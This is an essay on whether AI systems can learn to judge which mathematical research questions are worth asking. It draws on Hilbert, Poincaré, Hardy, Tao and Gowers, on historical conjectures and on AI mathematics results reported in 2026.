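# Can AI systems learn to judge which research questions are worth asking?

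## What it means to judge a research question, and why it matters now

A research question is one that nobody has answered yet but that someone could try to answer. Researchers have many more questions than they have years to spend on them, so they have to choose. They choose mostly by a feel for what is worth doing, which they can only partly put into words. This is usually called research taste, the ability to judge, before anyone knows the outcome, which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. In 2026 AI systems began to answer open questions in mathematics by the hundred, and some research groups are now building systems to propose and rank questions as well. So it now matters in practice whether a machine can learn research taste and, if it can, who should decide what is worth asking.

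Mathematics is probably the easiest place to study this. Many of its questions are conjectures, precise statements that someone has proposed as probably true but nobody has yet proved or refuted. A conjecture usually has a date and an author, and historians can follow what became of it for a century or more. The correctness of a proof is not a matter of opinion, so one can judge the quality of the question separately from the quality of the answer. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of the prime numbers, in 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, settled it 167 years later, on 20 November 2026, working with the company's internal Claude models.

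### Four activities

"Doing mathematics" covers at least four activities, and the problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind illustrate all of them.

Erdős *posed* the problems by formulating questions that nobody had written down before. *Choosing* among them is separate work, since many attracted little attention and later turned out to be easy, while others became central to whole subfields. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, therefore asked the mathematician Thomas Bloom to pick the unsolved ones he believed were both significant and difficult. He picked 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026, by a procedure that Epoch AI describes as highly subjective. Most AI systems for mathematics work on *answering* problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an AI agent that resolved 9 of 353 open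 Erdős problems at a few hundred dollars each. Finally, someone has to *judge the answer*, deciding whether it is correct and how much it adds to what people understand.

Skill at posing questions, choosing among them, or refereeing finished work is weak evidence of skill at the others. A referee can examine a finished proof, but someone choosing a question has to predict what an answer would be good for before there is one. Choosing also requires a list of candidate questions, and only posing adds to that list. Mathematicians tend to rate posing highly. According to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which describes a test of AI systems on solved but unpublished problems, discovering interesting conjectures and the right definitions for studying them is at least as important as proving them.

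### Importance, chance and cost

People who call a research question "good" may mean that it is important, fruitful, or tractable. Its importance is how much having the answer would matter, regardless of the effort needed to get it. Its fruitfulness is how much further knowledge (theorems, methods, concepts, new questions) the question or work on it leads to. Its tractability is how likely researchers are to answer it with a given amount of effort.

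A simple rule combines importance with tractability:

score = importance × chance of success ÷ cost

The score is a question's expected value per unit of effort. Suppose question A is important but very hard, while question B is less important but almost certain to be answered. Now suppose AI makes both easier.

| Question | Importance | Chance of success | Cost | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
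| A, without AI | 100 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B, without AI | 10 | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |
| A, with AI | 100 | 0.6 | 1 | 60 |
| B, with AI | 10 | 0.95 | 0.3 | about 32 |

A sensible researcher works on B without AI and on A with it. The order reverses because A's chance of success rose twelvefold, while B's was already 0.9 and had almost no room to rise. The fall in cost did not contribute, because both costs fell tenfold. A probability cannot exceed 1, but importance has no such limit, so as answers become easier to get, differences in importance account for more of the difference between scores.

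Mistakes about importance also matter more with AI. Suppose the researcher rates A's importance at 10 when it should be 100. Without AI, the mistake doesn't change the choice, because A scores 0.05 instead of 0.5 and B scores higher either way. With AI, A scores 6 instead of 60, so the researcher chooses B even though A is the better question.

These numbers are invented, and different ones could give a different result. If AI had cut both costs but left A's chance at 0.05, A would score 5 and B would still be the right choice. The argument holds only if AI helps with hard, important questions as well as easy ones, and the results of 2026 provide evidence on whether it does.

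The rule also leaves out whatever a question yields beyond its own answer. Xi Nanhua, the president of the Chinese Mathematical Society, gives an example in *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), a Beijing Daily article on AI and mathematics. Euclid proved more than two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes. Euler later proved it again with infinite series, and his proof opened the field of analytic number theory. Under the rule, Euler's project would have scored close to zero because everybody already knew the answer.

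Answering one question can also make another trivial or bring it within reach, but the rule considers each question separately. Its cost term usually covers the work of finding an answer but not the work of understanding it, which may be the larger part once machines find the answers. Struggling with a question can also be valuable to the person who does it. Henry Yuen worked for years on a problem in quantum complexity that an AI system solved in 2026. In an account that thezvi reproduces in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Yuen wrote that the period taught him a great deal of mathematics and that he would not want to trade it away. He also wondered what comes after AI has answered his favourite problems, since "it's not so easy to find a favorite problem". The rule can't help him find one, because it only ranks questions already on a list.

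The largest gap is the importance figure, which nobody knows how to measure. How mathematicians judge a conjecture's importance is a separate subject.

### What AI systems did in 2026

The AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. During training, a procedure gradually adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs improve by some measure. In one widely used kind of training, that measure is a reward, a score that goes up when an output is good, and the procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, attributes AI's rapid progress in mathematics to the fact that answers there are unusually easy to verify, and therefore easy to reward. No comparable check exists for whether a question was worth asking, and the dispute over whether AI can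 learn this judgment is mainly about whether training can work without one.

The strictest check on an answer is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians or AI systems write proofs that a computer can verify step by step. A successful check shows that the proof establishes the statement as typed, but, as the researcher Zhu Bin points out in the 北京日报 article, it does not show that the statement is the one the person writing it had in mind. Most proofs in Lean draw on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, and using its standard definitions makes such a mismatch less likely.

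On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups of results and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of roughly 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer regard as normal for work at the frontier. They also judged that at least three of the results were at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. So AI did help with hard questions of the kind that A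 stands for.

The answers were also cheap to produce. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000. That figure covers only the successes. If each failed attempt used as much computing, the cost per result would be about eleven times higher, still little compared with a mathematician's salary. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). But Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to work through the papers and find out which contained new ideas (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock*).

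People had posed these problems, some of them generations ago, and OpenAI had decided to give them to its model. A group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that the sentence was widely mocked, and imagines Hardy asking Ramanujan who had ordered all those identities. The mockery is fair if the sentence means that research must be commissioned. But the complaint has some merit, because a mathematician who poses a problem has not decided that a company should answer it this year.

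The choice of problems may also have delayed results that AI models could already produce. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had reported answers to ten long-standing problems, found by an early version of the company's model Astra for about $2,000 of computing in total. Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Anthropic's Fable, a model already in use, and had answers to five within a day, according to thezvi. Fable could have solved those five before the announcement if anyone had tried it on them. But the success was partly due to hindsight, because Alpöge knew that these ten problems could be solved. People who try such models on problems without knowing this succeed less often.

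Alberto quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying, after the August announcement, that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics "or posing interesting new conjectures". This was an informal remark about one model, which OpenAI had aimed at existing problems, not a test result.

Applied to AI in general, Brown's remark is already too strong about posing conjectures, because some systems do propose them. *MECA* (2026) describes an agent that constructs conjectures from broad mathematical sources instead of starting from a target that people supply. Adrien's *Cette IA fouille des milliers d’articles* (2026) describes FAR, a system that went through thousands of mathematics papers, not necessarily with a precise problem to solve, and kept 77 results that looked promising enough for researchers to examine. It is less clear whether machines can propose conjectures that are "interesting",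 as Brown's remark puts it. In *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026), only 40 of the distinct machine-made conjectures, or 9.5%, came through testing without a counterexample, and a person often still had to judge their novelty and significance. Cai Yunfeng, an applied mathematician in Beijing, told 北京日报 after the October release that AI can try to put forward conjectures but may not be able to tell which problems deserve study.

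### What a judge of questions could aim at

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that AI agents already produce ideas and conjectures faster than anyone can read them. Something has to sort this output, and the common remedy is a language-model judge, which rates or compares questions, results or proposals. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026) gives the instructions for one such judge. The judge can search the literature and run computations, and it must score each clear conjecture from 1 to 3 on several scales, including interest, where 1 means that few would care, and ambition, which runs from a routine exercise to a major open problem. It must also list its objections and decide whether work on the conjecture should proceed, wait for a revision or stop.

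Researchers commonly report the quality of a judge as pairwise accuracy or AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Pairwise accuracy is the share of question pairs in which the judge picks the question that a reference label prefers, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC suits cases where some items were selected and others were not, such as the 68 Erdős problems on Bloom's list and the several hundred off it. It is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen selected item above a randomly chosen unselected one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two selected problems get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three unselected ones get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the selected problem scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.83.

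Either number is only as meaningful as the label it is based on, and the label depends on what the judge is for. If the aim is *matching*, or agreeing with today's experts, Bloom's list would serve as the label, and a high score would show that the judge shares Bloom's taste, whether or not Bloom is right. *Forecasting* which questions will prove valuable requires a label based on what happened later, which means waiting or using old questions whose outcomes are known. It usually also means settling for a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as citations, because nobody can measure value directly.

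The most ambitious aim is *improving* on the experts by finding good questions that they would miss. A test that scored a judge by its agreement with Bloom would penalize it each time it rightly disagreed. Existing lists can't show which of the missed questions are good, because the experts left them off, and somebody would have to pursue them to find out. As of June 2026, *First Proof Second Batch* had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI systems produce interesting new conjectures.

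## What mathematicians mean by an important conjecture

Nobody can measure importance, but several mathematicians have written down what they look for in a problem. In *Mathematical Problems*, David Hilbert (1900) warned that judging a problem's value in advance is difficult and often impossible, because that value depends on what science eventually gains from the problem. He still said that a good problem should be clear and easy to understand, and hard enough to attract people without defeating every effort. It should also point towards undiscovered truths.

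Henri Poincaré wrote in 1908 that anyone can combine known mathematical objects in new ways, but almost all the combinations are worthless, so invention is mostly selection. He measured a result's worth by how much thinking it spares people later, and prized results that bring order to things long known but apparently unrelated. He thought mathematicians select by a sense of beauty, following rules so subtle that they feel them but can hardly state them.

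In 1940, G. H. Hardy found the word "important" too ambiguous and preferred "serious". A serious theorem connects significant ideas. A significant idea is deep, and it is general in the sense that it turns up in many constructions and proofs. Hardy insisted that a theorem's consequences are only evidence of its seriousness, and compared this to Shakespeare, whose enormous influence on the English language is not what made him a good poet.

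In *Conjecture*, Mazur (1997) pointed to conjectures that organise research before anyone proves them. The Beilinson conjectures are an example, because mathematicians had to develop a good deal of new mathematics just to state them. In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao listed 21 kinds of good mathematics, from rigour and elegance to teaching and public relations. Only two are clearly about choosing questions: "vision", such as a fruitful set of conjectures, and "taste", such as a research goal that affects important topics. His example for the first item, problem-solving, is a breakthrough on an important problem, which assumes that the problem's importance is already established.

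### Six qualities, none of them enough

Six qualities recur in these accounts: consequences, connections between areas, depth, surprise, simplicity of statement, and resistance to known methods. Important conjectures often have several of them, but none is enough on its own.

A conjecture has consequences if other results follow once someone proves it. The Riemann hypothesis has many, since number theorists have spent decades proving theorems that assume it. But counting consequences isn't enough to measure importance. Joining the Riemann hypothesis, Goldbach's conjecture and the Collatz conjecture with the word "and" produces a statement that has every consequence of all three, yet is not a better conjecture than any of them.

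Tao's example of a connection is Furstenberg's analogy between combinatorial number theory and ergodic theory, which studies how systems behave over long periods. Furstenberg made the analogy precise, so that mathematicians could prove theorems in one area with the methods of the other. A conjecture can also mention two areas without usefully connecting them. For example, one could conjecture that for infinitely many n, the nth decimal digit of π equals the last digit of the nth prime, but people would learn very little about π or the primes from the answer. Poincaré thought that the most fruitful combinations draw on distant fields, but also that most combinations of distant fields produce nothing useful.

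Depth is harder to define. Hardy pictured mathematical ideas as arranged in layers, with deeper ideas in lower layers. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes uses nothing beyond divisibility, so Hardy considered the theorem very important but not very deep. He considered the prime number theorem, which estimates how many primes lie below a large number, much deeper because its proof used the theory of functions of a complex variable. But trivial results can also rest on deep ones. The prime number theorem implies that every string of digits, such as 20261205, is the beginning of some prime. This result is a curiosity, even though its usual proof reaches just as many layers down.

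Surprise has a similar weakness. Apart from palindromes and numbers that end in zero, the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals are 8712 (4 × 2178) and 9801 (9 × 1089). This is surprising, but Hardy thought it fit only for puzzle columns, because neither the fact nor its proof leads to anything more general. Dvoretzky's theorem is surprising in a more useful way. It implies that a symmetric convex body, however irregular, has a cross-section that is almost an ellipsoid if the body has enough dimensions. According to Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, mathematicians in many areas learned a new way to use randomness from Vitali Milman's proof.

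Fermat's last theorem shows the appeal of a simple statement. The theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert called the problem "apparently unimportant", yet it led Ernst Kummer to invent ideal numbers, which became central to number theory. The invented conjecture about π is just as short. The Beilinson conjectures show that an important conjecture need not be simple.

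Resistance to known methods matters because any solution then requires a new one. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set containing a positive proportion of the whole numbers must contain evenly spaced runs of every length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23. Felix Behrend's construction ruled out a whole class of elementary approaches. Tao notes that any proof would therefore have to be non-trivial, and so presumably interesting. Endre Szemerédi's eventual proof introduced a tool that mathematicians now use widely. Other problems are hard but less promising. Finding three cubes that add up to a given number can take an enormous search, and nobody found them for 42 until 2019. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that more computing power settles a few more such numbers, but that it is unclear how far this counts as progress.

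Some of these qualities are also easier than others to judge before a conjecture is proved. Mathematicians can tell from the statement whether it is simple, and from failed attempts whether it resists proof. They can also find some of its consequences by proving theorems of the form "if this conjecture is true, then …". But Hardy's examples of depth and surprise were theorems that already had proofs.

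### Difficulty, fame, beauty and truth

People easily confuse importance with difficulty, because easy questions have usually been answered already. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes a theorem that he ranks second among his own results and that was "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that something like it should exist and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. He then used one of those definitions to settle a classical conjecture, and his reputation came from the conjecture. In *Math Depth/Maddy*, a contributor to an online discussion of the foundations of mathematics takes a more extreme view, valuing Gödel's second incompleteness theorem purely for its information content. The theorem says that no consistent formal system of a broad kind can prove its own consistency, and the contributor would not care if the proof were very easy.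 That seems right about the value of an answer, although the contributor admits that "information content" is hard to make coherent across mathematics.

A conjecture's fame is only loosely related to its importance. Bessis quotes William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982, asking whether there is any real reason that Fermat's last theorem or the Poincaré conjecture matters. Thurston answered that they matter because of the understanding people gained by working on them, rather than because of what they state. Gowers writes that mathematicians will remember a theorem that settles a famous problem, but that only a handful will study it in detail if it fits into no larger framework.

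Poincaré and Hardy partly disagreed about beauty. Poincaré thought the most useful combinations were exactly the most beautiful ones. Hardy made beauty the first test of mathematics but held that a chess problem can be beautiful and still unimportant. Poincaré also admitted that some of his sudden ideas were false, and that these would nearly always have been elegant if true. So a sense of beauty may help mathematicians decide what to try, but it can mislead them about whether a statement is true.

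Evidence that a conjecture is true doesn't show that the answer would matter. The conjecture about π, for example, is very probably true, because the digits ought to match about one time in ten. Mazur (2012), in *Is it plausible?*, describes how mathematicians form expectations from analogies, computations and special cases. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that such expectations are about whether there is likely to be a reason for the statement to hold. False conjectures can also be valuable. The most ambitious of the Erdős–Turán conjectures was false, but mathematicians learned from Behrend's refutation what kind of proof to look for.

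### Three famous problems

There are 50,847,534 primes below one billion, and a standard smooth formula overestimates that count by about 1,700. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count, which here is about 31,600. Gowers lists the hypothesis among a few problems of universally acknowledged importance, so central that mathematicians can justify many smaller results by what they reveal about it. Since the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, the theorems that had assumed it now hold unconditionally.

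Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 100 = 3 + 97. People believe it because a large even number should have many such sums. Near one million, about one number in fourteen is prime. If primes fell at random, then of the 500,000 ways to split a million into two parts, roughly 500,000 ÷ 14², or about 2,500, would give two primes. The expected count grows for larger numbers, so an exception becomes less and less likely. But far fewer theorems depend on the answer. Most of the conjecture's value has come from methods people developed while working on it. Hardy and Littlewood, for example, extended their circle method to attack it, and Klaus Roth later used that method in the first big step towards Szemerédi's theorem.

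The Collatz problem is the easiest of the three to explain. Start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. From 7, the sequence climbs to 52 and reaches 1 after 16 steps. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. It has few known consequences, and its links to the main areas of mathematics are weaker than those of the other two. The best argument for its importance is probably that a proof might need a general method for analyzing simple rules applied repeatedly, and such a method would be worth much more than the answer.

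The Riemann hypothesis differs from the other two conjectures in its consequences and its connections to the rest of mathematics. Difficulty, fame and likelihood of truth can hardly explain why it ranks highest, because all three conjectures are famous, went unsolved for generations and were widely believed by mathematicians. Ranking them by simplicity would put the Riemann hypothesis last.

Much of the value of the Goldbach and Collatz conjectures is that they test mathematicians' methods. Hilbert cites Johann Bernoulli, who posed a problem hoping that others would use it this way. Strictly speaking, this is fruitfulness rather than importance, and AI may affect the two differently. Solving a big conjecture used to show that someone had produced a new concept, and Bessis argues that with AI it no longer does. If so, a machine proof of Goldbach's conjecture that taught people nothing would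 lack most of what they had hoped to get from the problem. Even an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, however, would establish the theorems that assume it.

### The two cultures

Mathematicians also differ in what they want from a problem. Gowers uses the name theory-builders for those who favour the view that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, and problem-solvers for those who favour the view that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both views, but many clearly lean towards one. Michael Atiyah, a theory-builder, said in an interview that he had practically never started with a particular problem to solve and preferred to follow up whatever caught his interest. Erdős is known far more for problems than for theory. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, the philosopher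 David Corfield (2007) says this division is the best available account of why Tao's taste differs from that of Corfield's own more theory-minded circle, but he urges care with the labels, which Gowers also calls an oversimplification.

The two groups can look at the same question and disagree about whether it is serious. In any group of six people, three all know each other or three are all strangers. For a larger number k in place of three, the smallest group that guarantees this has R(k) people. When Gowers wrote, mathematicians knew that R(k) lay between roughly 2^(k/2) and 4^k. For k = 10 that means somewhere between 32 and about a million. Gowers considered it a major problem whether one could replace the 4 by anything smaller, and spent months on it without success, while feeling "almost embarrassed" to say so because many colleagues would see only a puzzle. (Mathematicians proved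 in 2023 that one can.)

Gowers argued that the problem deserved to be taken seriously because a solution was almost bound to introduce a major new technique. The proof of the 4^k bound uses small neighbourhoods of a few people and discards most of the group. A better bound seemed to require an argument about the whole group at once, and nobody had an example of such an argument to follow. A theory-builder could accept this reason, but seeing it takes experience of failing at the problem, and a list of the problem's known consequences would not have revealed it.

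The two sides even use the word "deep" differently. A theory-builder tends to call theorem A deep because its proof uses theorem B, which uses theorem C. Results in combinatorics often have short, self-contained proofs, so they look shallow by that standard. Gowers replies that these results depend on one another through general principles, such as making a choice at random, and that nobody would have found the later proofs without those principles. A program that measured depth by counting the theorems a proof cites would miss this dependence.

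### One quality or several?

Tao argues that mathematical quality has many dimensions, with no obvious single ordering and no general agreement about their weights. This mostly counts against the idea that all these qualities are signs of one underlying thing, which a judge could learn while ignoring the disagreements. *Situating "Ethics in Mathematics" as a Philosophy of Mathematics Ethics Education* (2022) takes lists like Tao's to mean that mathematics is good if it has at least one quality on the list. That rule can identify good work but can't rank two good pieces, which a judge of questions has to do.

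Tao tentatively suggests that the qualities may be different aspects of one thing, since work that is good in one sense tends to lead to work that is good in others. His evidence is the history of Szemerédi's theorem, in which a question about whole numbers led to new ideas about large graphs, new results in ergodic theory and several further proofs. The story is impressive, but Tao chose it because it went well. Showing that the qualities usually go together would also require examining conjectures that had one of them and led nowhere.

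Philosophers debating mathematical depth have not found a single quality either. *Philosophia Mathematica* devoted an issue to the subject in 2015, in which Andrew Arana's *On the Depth of Szemerédi's Theorem* starts from the fact that there is no widely accepted account of depth. Davis (2015), in *Current issue of Philosophia Mathematica devoted to mathematical depth*, points out a difficulty with Hardy's account. Hardy called the prime number theorem deep because its proof needed powerful methods from the theory of functions, but Erdős and Atle Selberg later proved it without them. Either their proof made the theorem less deep, which is odd, or depth is a property of proofs and not of theorems.

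*Depth and Explanation in Mathematics* (2015) argues that, at least in some cases, one proof can be deeper than another because it better explains why the theorem holds. That is plausible, but it doesn't help with a conjecture that has no proof. Cheng (2022), in *On the Depth of Goedel's Incompleteness Theorems*, instead explains the depth of Gödel's results by their influence, fruitfulness and unity. Influence and fruitfulness take time to appear, so on this account too, nobody could fully see how deep a result was when it was new. I think the evidence shows, at most, that depth is several qualities that often occur together.

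### Teaching a judgement that experts do not share

When mathematicians judge conjectures on several qualities, the ranking of two conjectures can depend entirely on how they weight those qualities. Suppose conjecture A scores 8 for consequences and 3 for resistance to known methods, while B scores 4 and 9. A mathematician who gives consequences 70% of the weight ranks A first, by 6.5 to 5.5. One who gives them 30% ranks B first, by 7.5 to 4.5. They agree on every fact about the two conjectures, so no further information would settle their disagreement. Other disagreements come from missing information, as when one mathematician knows of a connection that another doesn't, and explaining it can resolve them. Someone collecting judgements to train an AI system would need to ask for reasons as well as rankings to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

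Disagreement also limits how well any judge can score. Suppose two equally large camps of mathematicians agree on how to rank 70% of pairs of conjectures and rank the other 30% in opposite ways. A judge that gets every agreed pair right will still match only half of the mathematicians on each disputed pair, so its pairwise accuracy against mathematicians picked at random can't exceed 70% + 15% = 85%. Given each mathematician's camp, it could in principle reach 100%. Researchers have to measure how much mathematicians actually disagree.

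Tao argues that the right weights depend on the state of a field, because one field may badly need solutions to pressing problems while another needs a theory to organise the results it has. A ranking from 1990 could therefore have been right then and be wrong now, so a system that learned from it would need to know the field and the date as well as the camp. Labels also reflect fashion, and when Gowers wrote, theory-building subjects were much more fashionable than problem-solving ones. A system that learned from prestige at that time would probably have marked down his problem about R(k).

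Training a judge on just one quality would remove the disagreement but leave out the other qualities. Tao describes several imaginary fields that pursue one or two virtues and neglect the rest. One is full of astounding conjectures on which nobody can make rigorous progress, and another keeps recasting old results in ever more technical frameworks. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) reports a 2026 lecture in which Tao warned that the use of generative AI in mathematics is particularly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one once people make it a target. It would probably be safer to have a judge score each quality separately and let mathematicians set and debate the weights.

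## Fruitfulness, and how well mathematicians have foreseen it

Some of a question's consequences can be seen before it is answered. For example, some theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof of the hypothesis would establish their conclusions. Those consequences aren't guaranteed, because if the hypothesis is false, the theorems establish nothing.

Other fruit appears only later, often when known methods fail and people invent new concepts to get further. Nobody can list those concepts in advance, because listing them would mean already having them. Collas (2026) similarly argues in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that when a program ranks mathematical ideas, whether people can build on an idea is a fact "not available at ranking time".

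### Concepts that pay off later

The hidden benefit of a research question is often a better definition. According to Tappenden's *Mathematical Concepts and Definitions*, a definition is fruitful if it has significant consequences, and one sign that a consequence is significant is that it helps explain why something is true.

Prime numbers are the simplest example. In school, a prime is defined as a number above 1 that has no divisors except 1 and itself. Any prime that divides a product also divides at least one of the factors. Among whole numbers above 1, any number with one of these properties has the other, so either could serve as the definition. This is no longer true once mathematicians add √−5 to the whole numbers. Then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). The number 2 can't be broken down any further, but it divides the second product without dividing either of its factors.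 Algebraic number theorists now define primes by the property about products, because the most significant facts about primes turned out to depend on it. Someone who knew only the whole numbers would have had little reason to prefer that definition.

Tappenden's main example comes from the law of quadratic reciprocity, which concerns the remainders that square numbers leave. Given two odd primes, we can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as the first on division by the second, and then ask the same question with the primes swapped. The two answers agree unless both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4, in which case exactly one answer is yes. With 3 and 7, for example, the square 1 leaves the same remainder as 7 on division by 3, but no square leaves the same remainder as 3 on division by 7. The Legendre symbol records each answer as 1, −1 or 0. It turned out to be a special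 case of the Artin symbol, which is central to a far more general theory, although its three-part definition looks like bookkeeping. Tappenden concludes that nobody can tell from the wording of a definition whether it is natural, and that finding out takes more mathematics. A judge that sees only the wording of a research question probably has the same difficulty.

Refuting a conjecture can also improve concepts. Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* is a classroom dialogue about Euler's formula, by which a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces equal 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 4, and a square picture frame gives 0. Lakatos thought it better to find the step in the proof that fails than to save the formula by declaring that these are not proper solids. The proof removes one face and flattens the rest onto a plane, which is impossible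 with a picture frame. The counterexample thus reveals a property that nobody had thought to name, and the theorem becomes one about solids that have it. Mathematicians later used the value of corners minus edges plus faces to count the holes in a surface.

Tanswell (2018), in *Conceptual engineering for mathematical concepts*, says Lakatos saw mathematical concepts as dynamic and open to improvement. But Lakatos's dialogue is a tidied-up history of one very successful formula, so it shows how a refutation can be fruitful but not how often that happens.

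### Gauss, Hilbert and the four colours

In 1816 Heinrich Olbers tried to interest Carl Friedrich Gauss in Fermat's last theorem, for which the Paris Academy was offering a prize. Gauss replied that as an isolated proposition it had "very little interest for me", because he could easily write down many such statements that nobody could prove or refute. As a Physics Forums discussion, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, points out, he went on to say that he hoped to advance a larger theory. In it the theorem would appear only as "one of the least interesting corollaries", in the translation given by Today in Science History. People often quote the first remark as a misjudgement. Gauss never completed his theory, but the eventual proof had something like this form. Andrew Wiles proved a large part of a conjecture linking two apparently unrelated areas, and Fermat's last theorem followed from it by earlier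 work of others.

Ernst Kummer's ideal numbers repair the kind of double factorisation that 6 has above. Historians think he was mainly looking for higher reciprocity laws, which extend quadratic reciprocity to cubes and higher powers. The usual case against Gauss is that Fermat's problem led Kummer to ideal numbers, as Hilbert said, but the dates make this doubtful. Kummer had written about the failure of unique factorisation in 1844, three years before Gabriel Lamé's flawed proof of Fermat's theorem brought that failure to wide attention. The theorem was still a good test of ideal numbers, since Kummer used them to prove it for many exponents at once.

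Gauss had always thought reciprocity would be fruitful. He found eight proofs of the quadratic law and saw that the higher laws would require new kinds of number. In 1900 Hilbert made proving the most general reciprocity law the ninth of his 23 problems, and mathematicians regard its solution as a landmark. Tappenden calls Gauss's instinct "astonishingly accurate". On this evidence, Gauss underrated Fermat's theorem a little but was right about which subject would be fruitful.

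Hilbert's best-known forecast went worse. In a lecture around 1920, he reportedly said that he might live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that the youngest people present might live to see one of Fermat's last theorem. But he said nobody in the room would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, which means that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Carl Ludwig Siegel, who was there, recalled this much later. The proofs came in the reverse order: 2^√2 in 1930, while Hilbert was still alive, Fermat in 1995 and Riemann in 2026.

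A random ordering of three problems has a one-in-six chance of being exactly backwards, so this is weak evidence about mathematicians' forecasts in general. It also concerns tractability rather than fruitfulness, which Hilbert predicted better. He wrote in 1900 that problems like the one about 2^√2 would certainly lead to entirely new methods, and they did. Alan Baker won a Fields Medal in 1970 largely for extending those methods. But Hilbert's prediction was fairly safe, because the problem had resisted every existing method.

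Nearly all the mathematics that came out of the four colour problem was hard to foresee. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Few other theorems depended on the answer. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found a mistake in it eleven years later. Heawood still used Kempe's main trick, swapping two colours along a chain of countries, to prove that five colours are enough. Other attempts to prove the theorem helped build graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines.

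Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many mathematicians were disappointed because the proof gave no short reason for the result. But the proof turned out to be useful in a way Guthrie could not have imagined. In 2005 Georges Gonthier verified a version of it in a proof assistant, a program like Lean, which showed that such programs could handle a long and difficult proof.

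### Erdős's prices and the unit distance conjecture

Erdős offered cash for solutions to some of his problems. These prizes are better evidence of foresight than an old letter, because he announced them before anyone knew the outcome and some are for problems that nobody has solved. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), Thomas Bloom treats the prizes as a rough measure of how much a problem interested Erdős. Erdős offered $300 for the unit distance problem in 1982 and $500 by 1995, though most of the rise only made up for inflation. A prize doesn't measure fruitfulness alone, since Erdős presumably offered more for problems he thought were harder.

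The unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs. Erdős did better in 1946 with a square grid. Because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, and shrinking the grid makes that distance 1. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give more pairs. The total grows like n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c, which is faster than n, but the exponent slowly falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, so that the exponent must approach 1. The best proven upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

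In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements whose exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount. Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) explains how the model's method differs from Erdős's. One can treat the grid as a system of numbers a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Erdős kept this system fixed and multiplied more and more primes together to get a distance that occurs often. The model instead kept the primes fixed and moved to number systems of higher and higher degree, which behave like grids in more and more dimensions. It then projected a piece of each grid back onto the plane. This works only if a quantity called the root discriminant stays bounded as the degree rises. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build systems with this property.

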